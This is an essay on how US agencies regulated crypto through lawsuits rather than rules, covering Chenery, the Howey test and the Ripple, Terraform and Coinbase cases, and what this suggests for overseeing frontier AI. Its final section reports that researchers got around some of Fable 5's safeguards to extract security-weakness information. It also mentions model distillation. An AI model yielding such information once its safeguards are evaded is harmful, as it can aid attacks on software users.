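# Regulation by enforcement in crypto and its lessons for overseeing frontier AI

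## Rules in advance and penalties afterwards

Regulation by enforcement means making policy for an industry by bringing cases under existing law when an agency could have written a general rule instead. From 2017 to 2025, the United States regulated cryptocurrency mainly this way. Federal agencies sued companies under statutes that Congress had passed decades before cryptocurrency existed, and the rest of the industry read the lawsuits to learn what the government would allow. US officials have also used older laws against individual AI developers, while the European Union and some US states have written rules for AI developers in advance.

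Ex ante regulation sets duties before anyone acts, such as licences, tests, disclosures or approvals. For example, a new driver has to pass a test before driving alone. Ex post enforcement imposes penalties, damages or orders afterwards. A driver who knocks down a cyclist pays compensation, and perhaps a fine. Most regimes mix the two, as road law does, and each depends on the other. A licence requirement means little if nobody punishes unlicensed drivers, and a speeding fine seems fair because the limit was posted. Critics of regulation by enforcement complain that people learn the rule from the penalty, like a driver who learns the speed limit from a fine. Lawyers discuss this complaint as a problem of fair notice, the principle that people must be able to know what the law requires before the state punishes them under it.

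### How a US agency makes policy

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), which governs how federal agencies work, separates rulemaking from adjudication. In rulemaking, which resembles legislation, the agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invites public comments. It considers the comments, revises the text and publishes a final rule, usually at least thirty days before the rule takes effect. Opponents can then challenge the rule in court, and they have sometimes won on economics alone. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court faulted the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets, for failing to weigh the costs of a rule on elections to company boards. Agencies have since had to support most rules with a detailed analysis of costs and benefits.

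Adjudication inside an agency resembles a trial. Staff investigate a firm or person and bring charges, and an official, often an administrative law judge employed by the agency, decides whether past conduct broke the law. The resulting order binds only the parties, but the agency can use it to announce a new reading of the statute that every similar firm must then take into account. *Administrative Procedure Act*, a guide from ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure, says that an agency may announce policy in such an order and that agencies normally combine rulemaking and adjudication. The guide also counts licensing decisions as adjudication. Agencies can therefore adjudicate before anyone acts as well as afterwards, so the distinction between rules and cases does not quite match the distinction between regulating in advance and regulating afterwards.

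The remaining route is a lawsuit in federal court, where an independent judge decides and a victory can set a precedent. Many such cases never reach judgment. Brummer, Yadav and Zaring (2024), in *Regulation by Enforcement*, compare an agency that settles to a prosecutor extracting a plea deal, and point out that the published settlement terms still shape what the public thinks the law is.

For years the SEC could choose freely between its own judges and the courts. The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed that choice in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), a case in which the SEC had fined an investment manager and a firm $300,000 in-house. The Court held that anyone facing civil penalties for securities fraud has a right to a jury. The SEC must therefore seek those penalties in court, but the decision does not require it to write a rule before it sues.

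Agencies also have gentler tools, such as guidance, speeches and "no-action letters", in which staff tell a company that they will not recommend a case against a plan it has described. A company can use such a letter in its planning but cannot fully rely on it, because the staff speak only for themselves and can change their minds.

### *SEC v. Chenery*

The freedom to choose among these routes comes from a dispute over the Federal Water Service Corporation, a utility holding company that was reorganising under SEC supervision in the late 1930s. While the SEC was reviewing its plans, the company's managers bought preferred stock on the open market that would have converted into more than 10 per cent of the new company's common stock. They hid nothing and committed no fraud, and no rule forbade the purchases. The SEC still refused to let them convert the stock as other holders could, and made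 them surrender it at cost plus accumulated dividends.

In 1943 the Supreme Court sided with the managers and threw out the order because the SEC had relied on judge-made principles of fairness that did not support it. The SEC reconsidered and reached the same result, this time based on its own experience with utility reorganisations, and the Court upheld it in 1947. The majority wrote that the choice between a general rule and an individual order "lies primarily in the informed discretion of the administrative agency." It reasoned that an agency may need to use individual orders when it could not have foreseen a problem, knows too little about it to set a rule, or finds that it varies too much from case to case for a general rule to cover.

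The managers objected that the SEC was applying a new standard to purchases they had already made. The Court answered that every case of first impression has a retroactive effect, and that judges should weigh the unfairness of this against the harm of allowing a result that defeats the statute.

Later readers have tended to remember the discretion but forget that, in the same opinion, the Court advised agencies to fill gaps in a statute through rules for the future "as much as possible". Lawson and Postell (2024) call the usual broad reading of the case a "serious overreading" and argue that the Constitution supports a strong presumption against lawmaking by adjudication. By contrast, Phillips (2021) writes in *A Change of Policy* that agencies once had a strong culture of making policy case by case but let it give way to rulemaking over several decades, and argues for bringing it back.

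The Court's practical reasons apply only partly to crypto. Brummer and colleagues count about 140 SEC actions related to crypto by mid-2023, so the agency can hardly claim inexperience. It could still point out that crypto products differ greatly from one another.

### A complaint older than crypto

The SEC was making policy through cases long before crypto existed. In the early 1960s Manuel Cohen, later the agency's chairman, argued that adjudication was sometimes the better way to announce new policy. The practice grew after 1972, when the agency gathered its investigators into a single Enforcement Division. According to the SEC Historical Society's *The Enforcement Division*, the division had only 165 attorneys, accountants and analysts in 1974 to police the largest securities markets in the world. It put special effort into a few large cases meant to teach everyone else a lesson, and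 publicised them heavily. In the backlash that followed, critics alleged that some of those cases penalised conduct nobody had previously understood to be illegal.

Roberta Karmel, an SEC commissioner from 1977 to 1980, made this complaint in her book *Regulation by Prosecution* (1982). In one of her examples, the SEC pursued companies that had bribed foreign officials to win contracts, on the grounds that they had failed to tell their shareholders. The companies typically settled on terms that restructured their boards. Karmel argued that the sums were too small to matter to investors, so the agency was using an investor protection law to pursue some other public goal. Sargent (1983), in *Book Reviews*, found the book rambling and suspected Karmel of defending her own record, but thought her basic point about the limits of the SEC's authority was hard to dispute.

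It is less clear who coined the phrase "regulation by enforcement". Verret (2024), in *The SEC Is Engaging In Regulation By Destruction*, credits Harvey Pitt, a former SEC general counsel and future chairman, with inventing it in 1990. The Historical Society places the backlash in the 1970s but cites a 1990 article by Pitt and Karen Shapiro, so the complaint may well be older than the phrase. By 2001 the SEC was using the phrase too. Companies had been passing earnings news to favoured analysts before the public heard it, and the agency told Congress that it had considered bringing a series of test cases for insider trading but decided to write a rule instead, to avoid what some might call "regulation by enforcement".

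Twenty years later, when the dispute was mainly about crypto, SEC chairman Gary Gensler dismissed the label, saying, "I just call it 'enforcement.'" Officials under the next administration adopted the critics' language. Carney and Mistry (2026) report in *SEC Retreats from 'Regulation By Enforcement' Approach* that Paul Atkins, who became SEC chairman in April 2025, promised to make policy through notice and comment.

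### When the practice is lawful, and when it is unwise

Brummer, Yadav and Zaring, three scholars of financial regulation, conclude that regulation by enforcement is mostly legal. Under *Chenery*, agencies may choose their method, and the APA contains no clause against evading its procedures. But courts insist on some consistency, and one appeals court warned that an agency may not move between cases "like a bee buzzing from flower to flower", making up rules as it goes. Selective inaction is largely safe from legal challenge. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners wanted the Food and Drug Administration to stop the use of certain drugs in executions, and the Supreme Court presumed that judges cannot review a decision not to enforce.

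Brummer and colleagues find the uncertainty in the opposite situation, where an agency brings a case specifically to avoid public comment. Neither *Chenery* nor *Heckler* settles whether it may. A defendant would also struggle to prove the motive, because many people take part in an agency's decisions and courts rarely order it to disclose its internal files. The article gives an example that looks suspicious. In 2018 the chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the derivatives regulator, proposed a rule for certain trading platforms. Industry objected, and a later chairman withdrew it in 2020. A year later the agency settled with a platform for operating without registration, and on the same day its staff published an interpretation that essentially restated the abandoned proposal.

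Even when an agency stays within the law, judges who think it has pressed too hard may reject its case or cut back its powers generally. Yet the courts have also given agencies one more reason to sue rather than make rules. Under the "major questions" doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides matters of vast economic or political significance. When Brummer and colleagues wrote, the Supreme Court had used the doctrine only against rules and rule-like orders.

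Their first policy argument against regulation by enforcement is that it gathers less information than rulemaking. In a rulemaking, the agency receives research, economic analysis and objections from people it has never heard of, whereas a lawsuit produces evidence about one defendant. Outsiders may file friend-of-the-court briefs, but neither the judge nor the agency has to answer them.

Regulation by enforcement is also less fair, because the agency chooses whom to sue. In *SEC v. Wahi* (2022), the SEC charged three individuals with insider trading in tokens and alleged that nine of the tokens were securities, but it did not sue the companies that had issued them or any exchange that listed them. That left three people with limited means to contest a point that mattered a great deal to the whole industry. A lawsuit can also chill a market from the day the agency files it, even if the agency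 later loses.

Brummer and colleagues think agencies should keep regulation by enforcement as an option, because cases are fast, let a regulator respond to emergencies, and limit the damage when it misjudges. They advise agencies to treat enforcement as a last resort for making new policy, publish guidance beforehand, weigh costs and benefits before suing as they would before writing a rule, respond to outside briefs, and act early in the life of a disputed practice. The first and last recommendations conflict, since an agency that tries everything else first will tend to sue late. Publishing guidance promptly would probably resolve this. The article's analysis is legal and institutional, and it does not measure whether markets under rules fared better than markets under lawsuits.

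Jai Massari, a lawyer and founder of the payments company Lightspark, argued at a June 2024 event that enforcement can work in a mature industry, where everyone can see how the old rules apply, but works badly where they cannot. *Regulating Blockchain and Crypto Technology via Enforcement* (2024), from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, summarises the event. Several of the speakers represented crypto businesses, which had an obvious interest in the answer. The distinction is still useful, and by this standard frontier AI is an immature industry.

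### Crypto, frontier AI and the comparison

A crypto token is a digital unit that people can hold and transfer. A blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, records who holds what. Some developers create and sell tokens to fund a venture, so the buyers resemble investors in a young company. Bitcoin, the oldest cryptocurrency, has no promoter raising money in this way. A crypto exchange is a business where customers trade tokens for ordinary money or other tokens. Large exchanges usually also hold their customers' assets, which customers may lose if the exchange fails.

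The SEC regulates securities, such as stocks and bonds. Anyone who sells securities to the public generally has to register them and disclose the risks, and the exchanges that trade them have to register too. The SEC's crypto cases rested on the Howey test, the Supreme Court's 1946 test for an investment contract. The CFTC polices fraud in commodity markets and regulates derivatives, which are contracts, such as futures, whose value depends on the price of something else.

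A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The same model can write software, draft a contract and help a chemist plan an experiment, so it is hard to assign to a single regulator. Training one costs so much that few companies try. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead in the United States, and Chinese firms such as Alibaba and Moonshot are some months behind. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run. The federal government has already used existing law to issue an order against Anthropic's models, in 2026.

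Some of what went wrong with crypto may have had little to do with lawsuits. Werbach (2023), in *Digital Asset Regulation*, names four properties that would trouble any regulator. Digital assets can take almost any form, so rules that depend on sharp categories don't work well. Decentralised systems make it hard to say who is responsible. Blockchains cross borders, and their users are scattered and often use pseudonyms. Werbach still thinks the law can reach crypto, because most of these systems keep some point of central control that a regulator can act on.

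Frontier AI shares part of that list. Its models are at least as adaptable as tokens, and a published model crosses borders as easily. But a handful of large, named companies build the most capable models, so an agency can readily find them to serve legal papers. A developer that learned its duties from a complaint would be in much the same position as a crypto exchange that did so, because that problem comes from the method of regulation and not the technology. Anonymous operators are largely a crypto problem, at least until someone runs a dangerous open-weight model in secret. The comparison therefore depends on separating the features of the crypto experience that came from the method of regulation, those that came from the nature of crypto, and those that would recur with frontier AI.

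## How the SEC made crypto policy through lawsuits

No federal statute mentioned crypto tokens when the SEC began to police them, so the agency relied on the term "investment contract" in the Securities Act of 1933. The Act lists investment contracts as securities, alongside stocks and bonds, but Congress did not define the term. The SEC's registration and disclosure rules applied to a developer's token sale if it was an investment contract; otherwise, the SEC usually had no authority over it.

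### The Howey test

The Supreme Court defined an investment contract in *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.* (1946). The company sold the public small plots of a Florida orange grove, with a promise to tend the trees and share the profits. The buyers had acquired land on paper, but the Court looked at the whole arrangement and decided that they had made an investment, because they were relying on the company to grow and sell the oranges.

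Under the Howey test, a transaction is an investment contract if it meets four conditions:

- The buyer invests money or something else of value.
- The money goes into a common enterprise, which usually means that the seller pools it, so that the buyers gain or lose together.
- The buyer expects a profit, as opposed to buying something to use.
- The buyer expects that profit to come from the efforts of someone else, such as the seller.

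The test applies to the whole arrangement around an asset, so neither an orange grove nor a piece of code is a security by itself. A token can therefore be part of an investment contract when a developer sells it to fund a network, and ordinary property when a customer later spends it there. The definition is deliberately loose so that promoters cannot escape the law by inventing a new kind of scheme. Lower courts have applied it to a pyramid scheme for selling cosmetics and to an online game in which players traded shares in imaginary companies.

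### From the DAO Report to the exchanges

Before 2017, the SEC's few crypto cases concerned ordinary frauds that involved payments in bitcoin. The agency turned to the tokens themselves in July 2017, with a report on The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. As Judge Ambro recounted in *Coinbase Inc v. SEC* (2025), investors paid in ether, Ethereum's own coin, and received tokens that let them vote on which projects to fund and share in any earnings. The SEC concluded that these tokens met the Howey test. It charged nobody but warned that securities law might apply to other token sales, depending on "the particular facts and circumstances".

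The DAO was an easy case because its tokens resembled shares. Utility tokens, which buyers can spend on the developer's service, were harder. In November 2018 the SEC settled with CarrierEQ, a start-up that had sold such tokens to fund a mobile app. The company paid a $250,000 penalty, offered buyers their money back and agreed to register the tokens. The SEC also sued Kik, a messaging company, in 2019 and LBRY, a video-sharing network, in 2021, and won both cases.

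Meanwhile, SEC officials gave informal guidance. William Hinman, who ran the division that reviews company disclosures, said in a June 2018 speech that Bitcoin and Ether did not appear to be securities, although he worried that developers were selling some utility tokens as investments. In 2019 the agency's staff published a list of factors for developers to consider. The commissioners adopted neither as official policy.

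The SEC argued against Kik, LBRY and others that anyone who buys a token for its future usefulness and its rising price has bought an investment contract. Judge Stephanos Bibas, in a separate opinion in the Coinbase case at the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted that this theory would cover almost every token, but the SEC sued few issuers and wrote no rule. Thousands of token sales went ahead undisturbed, and the crypto market grew to $3 trillion.

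Prices then collapsed in 2022. TerraUSD, a token designed to stay worth one dollar, failed in the middle of the year, and FTX, a large exchange whose managers were defrauding its customers, failed in November. Between the two failures, Gensler said he believed the vast majority of the nearly 10,000 crypto tokens were securities. If he was right, every large exchange was probably breaking the law. On 5 June 2023 the SEC sued Binance, the world's largest exchange, which later pleaded guilty in a separate criminal case. The next day it sued Coinbase, the largest exchange in the United States, for operating as an exchange, a broker and a clearing agency (a business that completes trades between buyers and sellers) without registering as any of them.

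The lists of tokens in the two complaints did not match, which made them an unreliable guide for other exchanges deciding which tokens to drop. Bibas found six tokens that the SEC called securities in the Coinbase complaint but left out of the Binance complaint, although Binance traded them too. Three more appeared only in the Binance complaint, although Coinbase traded them. The SEC had written that its lists were not exhaustive, so it had not contradicted itself outright. It had also sued only the exchanges, not the issuers of those tokens.

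The most widely used count of these cases comes from *SEC Cryptocurrency Enforcement*, a yearly report by the financial litigation consultancy Cornerstone Research. Blockworks' *Gensler's SEC brought 46 crypto-related enforcements in 2023* (2024) gives the total as 173 actions between 2013 and 2023, with 97 in the nine years up to 2021, 30 in 2022 and 46 in 2023. The consultancy later raised its 2023 figure to 47, according to The D&O Diary's *Cornerstone Research Crypto Enforcement at the SEC* (2025). In 2024 the number fell to 33. Cornerstone Research's press release *Enforcement during Gensler administration was considerably higher than during the previous administration* (2025) notes that the SEC brought half of those in September and October, just before the presidential election. September is also the last month of the agency's financial year, when it always files a large share of its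 cases, so the timing may have had little to do with politics.

### From investigation to settlement

An SEC case begins with a private investigation, in which staff collect documents and question witnesses. If the staff decide to recommend charges, they usually send the target a Wells notice, a letter that describes the likely charges and invites a written reply. The commissioners then vote on whether to sue. The SEC sent Coinbase a Wells notice in March 2023 and sued the company less than three months later.

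Most targets settle, often before the SEC has filed anything. The company accepts a penalty and other conditions, usually without admitting or denying the charges. If the case stays inside the agency, the commissioners issue an order whose findings don't bind anyone else. If it goes to court, a judge approves the terms without deciding the disputed points of law. Either way, the settlement sets no precedent. Other companies can learn from it what the SEC believed and what one defendant was willing to pay to settle, but not whether the SEC would have won.

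In 2023, 20 of the SEC's 46 crypto actions were administrative proceedings, and settlements brought $281 million in penalties, according to a Cornerstone breakdown carried by JD Supra. To get an answer from a judge, a company had to refuse to settle and pay for years of litigation, as Ripple Labs did.

### Ripple and Terraform

Ripple is a payments company that sold XRP, the token of a blockchain called the XRP Ledger. It sought legal advice before the ledger's public launch, and in February 2012 the law firm Perkins Coie advised that XRP tokens would probably be securities if Ripple sold them to investors. In a later memo, the lawyers saw a "compelling argument" that the tokens were not securities and only a small risk that the SEC would disagree, but they warned that the risk would grow if Ripple promoted XRP as an investment.

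The SEC sued Ripple on 22 December 2020, after the company had been selling its XRP token for years. Judge Analisa Torres, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, gave her main ruling on 13 July 2023, in which she had to apply the Howey test separately to different ways of selling XRP.

Ripple had raised $728 million by selling XRP to institutions, such as investment funds, under written contracts. Torres held that these sales met every part of the test. The institutions paid money, Ripple pooled it, and the buyers could reasonably expect the company to spend it on improving the XRP network and so raise the price. Some had also agreed not to resell their tokens for a time, which would make little sense for someone who wanted to use XRP as a currency.

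Ripple had raised another $757 million by selling XRP through anonymous trades on exchanges. Torres held that these sales failed the last part of the test. Buyers could not tell whether their money was going to Ripple or to some other holder of XRP, so they had no particular reason to expect Ripple to use it. Ripple had also distributed $609 million worth of XRP to employees and others who paid no cash, and Torres held that these transfers were not investment contracts either.

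Under the ruling, the law protected professional funds but not the public buying on exchanges, an odd result given that Congress wrote it largely to protect small investors. According to BCLP's *Recent Federal Court Decision Causes a Ripple in the Crypto Industry* (2023), Gensler said he was disappointed by the part about exchange buyers and that the SEC would carry on with its other crypto cases.

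Eighteen days later Judge Jed Rakoff, of the same court, disagreed. The SEC had sued Terraform Labs, the developer of TerraUSD and its companion token, LUNA. Terraform had told buyers that they could earn up to 20 per cent by depositing TerraUSD in a program called Anchor. It had also said that money from selling LUNA would go into developing its network and raise LUNA's value. Rakoff refused to treat buyers on exchanges differently from institutional buyers. "Howey makes no such distinction between purchasers," he wrote. Terraform had made its promises to everyone, so a person who bought LUNA on an exchange had as much reason as a fund to expect profits from the company's work.

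The two rulings initially carried slightly different weight. Akin Gump's *Judges in the Southern District of New York Divided* explains that Torres ruled after both sides had gathered their evidence, whereas Rakoff was deciding whether to dismiss the case and had to assume that the SEC's allegations were true. That difference disappeared in December 2023, when Rakoff held on a full record that Terraform's main tokens were securities. The companies' promises may also have differed, and a judge could perhaps reconcile the two results by asking how heavily each company had advertised. But the judges' reasoning conflicts, because Torres asked whether buyers knew where their money was going, while Rakoff asked what the company had led them to expect.

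A developer who read both opinions could learn that selling tokens directly to funds while suggesting the price would rise was a securities offering, but not whether it was safe to sell the same tokens through an exchange. The opinions were even less help to exchanges, because neither judge decided when a trading platform has to register. Mayer Brown reminded clients in *Ripple Is Not a Tidal Wave* (2023) that neither ruling bound any other court. In the SEC's suit against Coinbase, another Manhattan judge held that crypto transactions could be investment contracts, then allowed Coinbase to appeal before trial (Bressler, *Coinbase Inc. v. SEC*, 2025).

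Even Ripple did not find out whether all its sales were legal. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Ripple Labs Inc. et al*, Judge Torres (2024) set the penalty at about $125 million in August 2024. The SEC had asked for about $1.95 billion, including the profits from the institutional sales and interest on them, while Ripple had argued for no more than $10 million. By then Ripple was mainly selling XRP to customers who used it to move money across borders, for example by changing dollars into XRP and XRP into pesos. Torres declined to decide whether those newer sales were legal. She did find that Ripple was pushing the boundaries of her earlier ruling and would probably break the registration law eventually, so she ordered it not to. Ripple complained that an order to obey the law gave it no guidance, but Torres replied that courts routinely issue such orders.

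Both sides appealed. The SEC filed its opening brief (2025) in mid-January, and both sides dropped their appeals in August, according to the SEC notice *Ripple Labs, Inc., Bradley Garlinghouse, and Christian A. Larsen* (2025). The case had lasted more than four and a half years, and the appeals court never ruled on sales through exchanges. Ripple had waited eleven years from the first legal memo to the first ruling. Frontier AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a court working at a similar pace would probably be ruling on a model that the developer had already withdrawn.

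### Coinbase asks for rules

Anyone may petition a federal agency to write a rule. Coinbase petitioned the SEC in July 2022, eleven months before the SEC sued it, asking for rules on when tokens are securities and how companies that deal in them can comply.

Much of the petition concerned practical obstacles. Securities must trade through registered brokers and exchanges, but people also use tokens to pay fees or vote on changes to a network, and they could hardly route each of those transactions through a broker. A network with no company behind it has nobody to file disclosures. Brokers must keep "physical possession or control" of customers' securities, and the SEC's staff generally did not accept holding a token's secret keys as sufficient. Coinbase also calculated that the capital rules for brokers might require a parent company to put in a dollar of its own cash for every dollar of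 tokens its broker held for customers.

After nine months without an answer to its rulemaking petition, Coinbase asked the Third Circuit to order the SEC to respond. The SEC denied the petition in a single paragraph in December 2023. It said that it disagreed that the existing rules were unworkable, had other priorities, and might learn more from work already under way.

On 13 January 2025, the Third Circuit rejected most of Coinbase's arguments. Coinbase had claimed that applying securities law to tokens was such a large policy change that the SEC had to make it by rule. The court answered that if the SEC stretches the law in a lawsuit, the defendant can ask a judge to dismiss the case, but the overreach does not oblige the agency to write a rule. Coinbase also relied on the reasons the Supreme Court gave in *Chenery* for proceeding case by case, such as an agency's lack of experience. The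 court read these as examples rather than a complete list. It added that the National Labor Relations Board, which oversees relations between employers and unions, has made nearly all its policy through individual cases.

Coinbase had also argued that the securities rules assume companies can follow them, and that this assumption no longer held for crypto. The court replied that laws often prohibit things people would like to do, and that a complicated new financial product may not fit the rules.

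The Third Circuit agreed with Coinbase on one point, that the SEC had not adequately explained its refusal. The court held that an agency can give slim reasons for refusing a petition, but not "vacuous" ones. Any of the SEC's three reasons might have been enough if the agency had supported it. In court, the SEC's lawyers gave a better reason, that judges had applied existing law to crypto for years without finding it unworkable. This came too late, because under the Supreme Court's 1943 decision in *Chenery* an agency has to defend its decision with the reasons it gave at the time.

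The Third Circuit sent Coinbase's petition back to the SEC for a proper explanation but declined to order the agency to write a rule. Courts order rulemaking only in extreme cases. The Third Circuit's example was a workplace safety agency that had failed for almost ten years to regulate a chemical that causes cancer. Coinbase's interests, by contrast, were mainly economic. People who petition for AI safety rules might meet this standard more easily because they could argue that delay endangers lives, but they would first need an agency with the power to write such rules.

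### The fair notice dispute

Crypto companies also argued that the SEC was punishing them for breaking rules it had never made clear. Courts ruled differently on this argument, largely because they disagreed about how precise a warning has to be.

Rakoff thought fair notice required only that a reasonable person in the industry would know their conduct might lead to an enforcement action. The SEC's earlier lawsuits over other tokens and its staff's 2019 list of factors had met that standard. Torres also held that Ripple had fair notice about its institutional sales, partly because of its own lawyers' advice (Donohue 2023, *Court's Ruling Splits Partly in Favor of SEC and Partly for Ripple*). The Third Circuit majority agreed that it was fair for the SEC to take the general position that some tokens may be securities. It accepted that applying the Howey test to a particular token might surprise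 a company, but said the company should raise this when the SEC sues it.

Bibas joined that opinion but went further, arguing that due process demands clearer notice when a law punishes than when it compensates victims. He considered fines for failing to register criminal in function, though civil in name, because they exist to punish and deter, and people cannot be deterred by a prohibition they do not know about. He added that the SEC was seeking penalties in its suits against exchanges although no victims were evident. Torres had faced a similar problem in the Ripple case, where she refused to make the company hand over its profits because the SEC had only speculative evidence that the institutions had lost money.

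Bibas also doubted that the SEC had given proper notice. The DAO Report covered only tokens that looked like shares, and at the hearing in the Coinbase case the SEC's lawyer would not say whether Bitcoin and Ether were securities. Coinbase had been screening tokens with a questionnaire based on the Howey test, and the SEC used the questionnaire to show that the company knew the law. A company that tries to work out its duties, as Ripple did with its lawyers and Coinbase with its questionnaire, creates evidence against itself, and Bibas asked why anyone would try to comply on those terms.

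He concluded that courts must bar penalties that companies could not reasonably have foreseen. He did not think the SEC necessarily needed a formal rule to make penalties foreseeable, since it could state its position on tokens clearly. His opinion is not binding, because he wrote only for himself on a question the court did not have to decide.

### The SEC's defence and its critics

In August 2021 Gensler told a conference that there was "actually a lot of clarity" about how securities law applied to tokens, and for the next three years he urged exchanges to register. The Howey test was 75 years old by then, and judges had applied it to assets more unusual than tokens. In his view, the companies understood the law well enough and had decided that obeying it would be too expensive. Ripple's lawyers had warned it of the legal risk in 2012. When Coinbase went public in 2021, it told investors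 that SEC officials' friendly remarks about crypto were not official policy.

He also answered the complaint that the old rules did not fit crypto. After the crash of 1929, Congress wanted exchanges, brokers and clearing agencies to register and follow separate rules, so that customers did not have to rely on the honesty of one business. Crypto exchanges combined these jobs and usually held their customers' assets too. If they could not register without splitting up, the law was arguably working as Congress intended, and FTX had just shown what could happen without that separation. The SEC told the Third Circuit that it would not replace rules governing a multi-trillion-dollar market just to make compliance easier for a few companies. Special rules for crypto would have rewarded companies for ignoring the existing rules and disadvantaged the brokers and exchanges that had paid to follow them.

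Coinbase replied that everyone already accepted that securities law could apply to some tokens, but companies wanted to know which ones and what they had to do about them. It called it a "truism" to say that this depended on the facts and circumstances. Gensler had also sounded less certain in May 2021, when he told Congress that crypto exchanges had no regulatory framework at either the SEC or the CFTC and that only Congress could really fix this.

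Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner who often dissented from the agency's crypto cases, thought it was unwilling to adapt. In a 2023 statement that Bibas quoted, she complained that the SEC treated its approach to exchanges as something that "must not—indeed cannot—be altered" to make room for new technology. In 2020 she had proposed an alternative, which the Commission never adopted. It would have exempted developers from the registration rules for three years while they built their networks, provided they published certain information. The laws against fraud would still have applied.

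The experience of companies that tried to register gives her argument some support. The SEC created a special category in 2021 for brokers that hold crypto securities, and by the time of the Coinbase case only one firm had managed to enter it. Bibas also cited two brokers, eToro and Cumberland, that accepted Gensler's invitation to register and then learned they could deal only in Bitcoin and Ether.

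The rulings support Gensler on the SEC's authority and its choice of method. Judges repeatedly agreed that tokens could be part of investment contracts, and the Third Circuit confirmed that the agency could proceed by lawsuit. The rulings also support his claim that the law was clear, at least for developers who raised money directly from investors. The claim is much harder to defend for exchanges, because two judges of the same court disagreed within three weeks about whether buying a token on an exchange could be a securities transaction. The judge in the Coinbase case then allowed an early appeal, which federal law permits only where there is substantial ground for a difference of opinion.

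No court decided whether the existing rules were workable. The Third Circuit called Coinbase's concerns "relevant and significant" but faulted the SEC only for failing to answer them. The SEC could have made the policy judgment that special rules would reward lawbreaking and refused to write them for that reason, if it had explained itself properly. The SEC's suit against Coinbase might have settled how much notice an exchange is entitled to, but the agency dropped it in February 2025, soon after the change of administration.

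## US action against AI developers under existing law

In June 2026 the Trump administration wanted to keep foreigners from using two new AI models made by Anthropic. No federal statute gave any agency the power to approve or withdraw an AI model, so the Commerce Department used export control law, which it more often applies to computer chips. Earlier that year the Pentagon had used two procurement laws against Anthropic. Like the SEC with crypto, both departments took statutes that Congress had passed for other purposes and applied them to a single company.

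### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. Mythos 5 is the more powerful, and the company offered it only to selected partners because it is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, and Anthropic offered it to the public.

A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order under which the government would vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Developers could choose whether to take part, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Anthropic says it had spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers.

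On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that immediately required it to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

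In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter did not explain the security concern. Officials had told the company only verbally that someone had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to the Cato Institute, Amazon researchers had found it and obtained information about security weaknesses from the model. Anthropic said that the weaknesses were minor and that other public models could find them too. It argued that no developer can yet make safeguards perfect, so withdrawing every model with a gap this narrow would halt new releases across the industry.

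Another motive may have been fear that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials had this fear, but the report relied on a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

The two sides negotiated for the rest of the month. In late June the department let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in a letter that Fortune (2026) quoted. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, he told Anthropic it no longer needed a licence for either model, and Fable 5 came back the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and deal with security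 risks, report malicious activity to the government and help develop standards for future models.

OpenAI also changed its Sol model at the government's request. Outsiders have even less to examine with a request than with a secret letter, because nobody can challenge a request in court. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, counts "closed-door pressure" and emergency export controls among the blunt tools that officials use because they have no standard process for evaluating a model's risks.

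### Is using a model online an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. The department usually does this by publishing lists of items and destinations. It can also send an is-informed letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously export without one.

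Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters covered specific buyers, and the department often followed them with a public rule. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national, which Just Security called unprecedented.

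Bloomberg obtained and published the letter four days after Anthropic received it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Commerce cited. One is a regulation about military intelligence users from a limited set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It is hard to see how that would justify cutting off a civilian customer in Canada, and the department did not say which military intelligence uses it had in mind. The other lets an agency place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. This seems closer to the government's concern, but it leaves open whether Anthropic was exporting anything when it answered a foreign customer's question.

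The department relied partly on the idea of a deemed export. Under its regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, an engineer in Texas who hands a controlled chip design to a visiting colleague from India may need the same licence as one who posts it to Delhi.

According to the Harvard Law Review essay, using a model online probably does not involve a "release" of this kind. A customer gets answers but never sees the model's source code, design or weights (the numbers it learned in training). The Commerce Department explained in a 2016 rule that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The department has also treated cloud computing, in which customers run programs on someone else's machines, as a service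 outside its export regulations. But if Anthropic's foreign employees worked directly with the weights, that probably does count as a release.

Commerce could counter that a determined user can take much more than a few answers. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of doing this. The essay compares distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software, which companies often distribute as object code, the form that a computer runs and people can barely read. A skilled programmer can sometimes recover the source code from it, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. The essay argues that if the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't create a release, the possibility of distillation shouldn't either.

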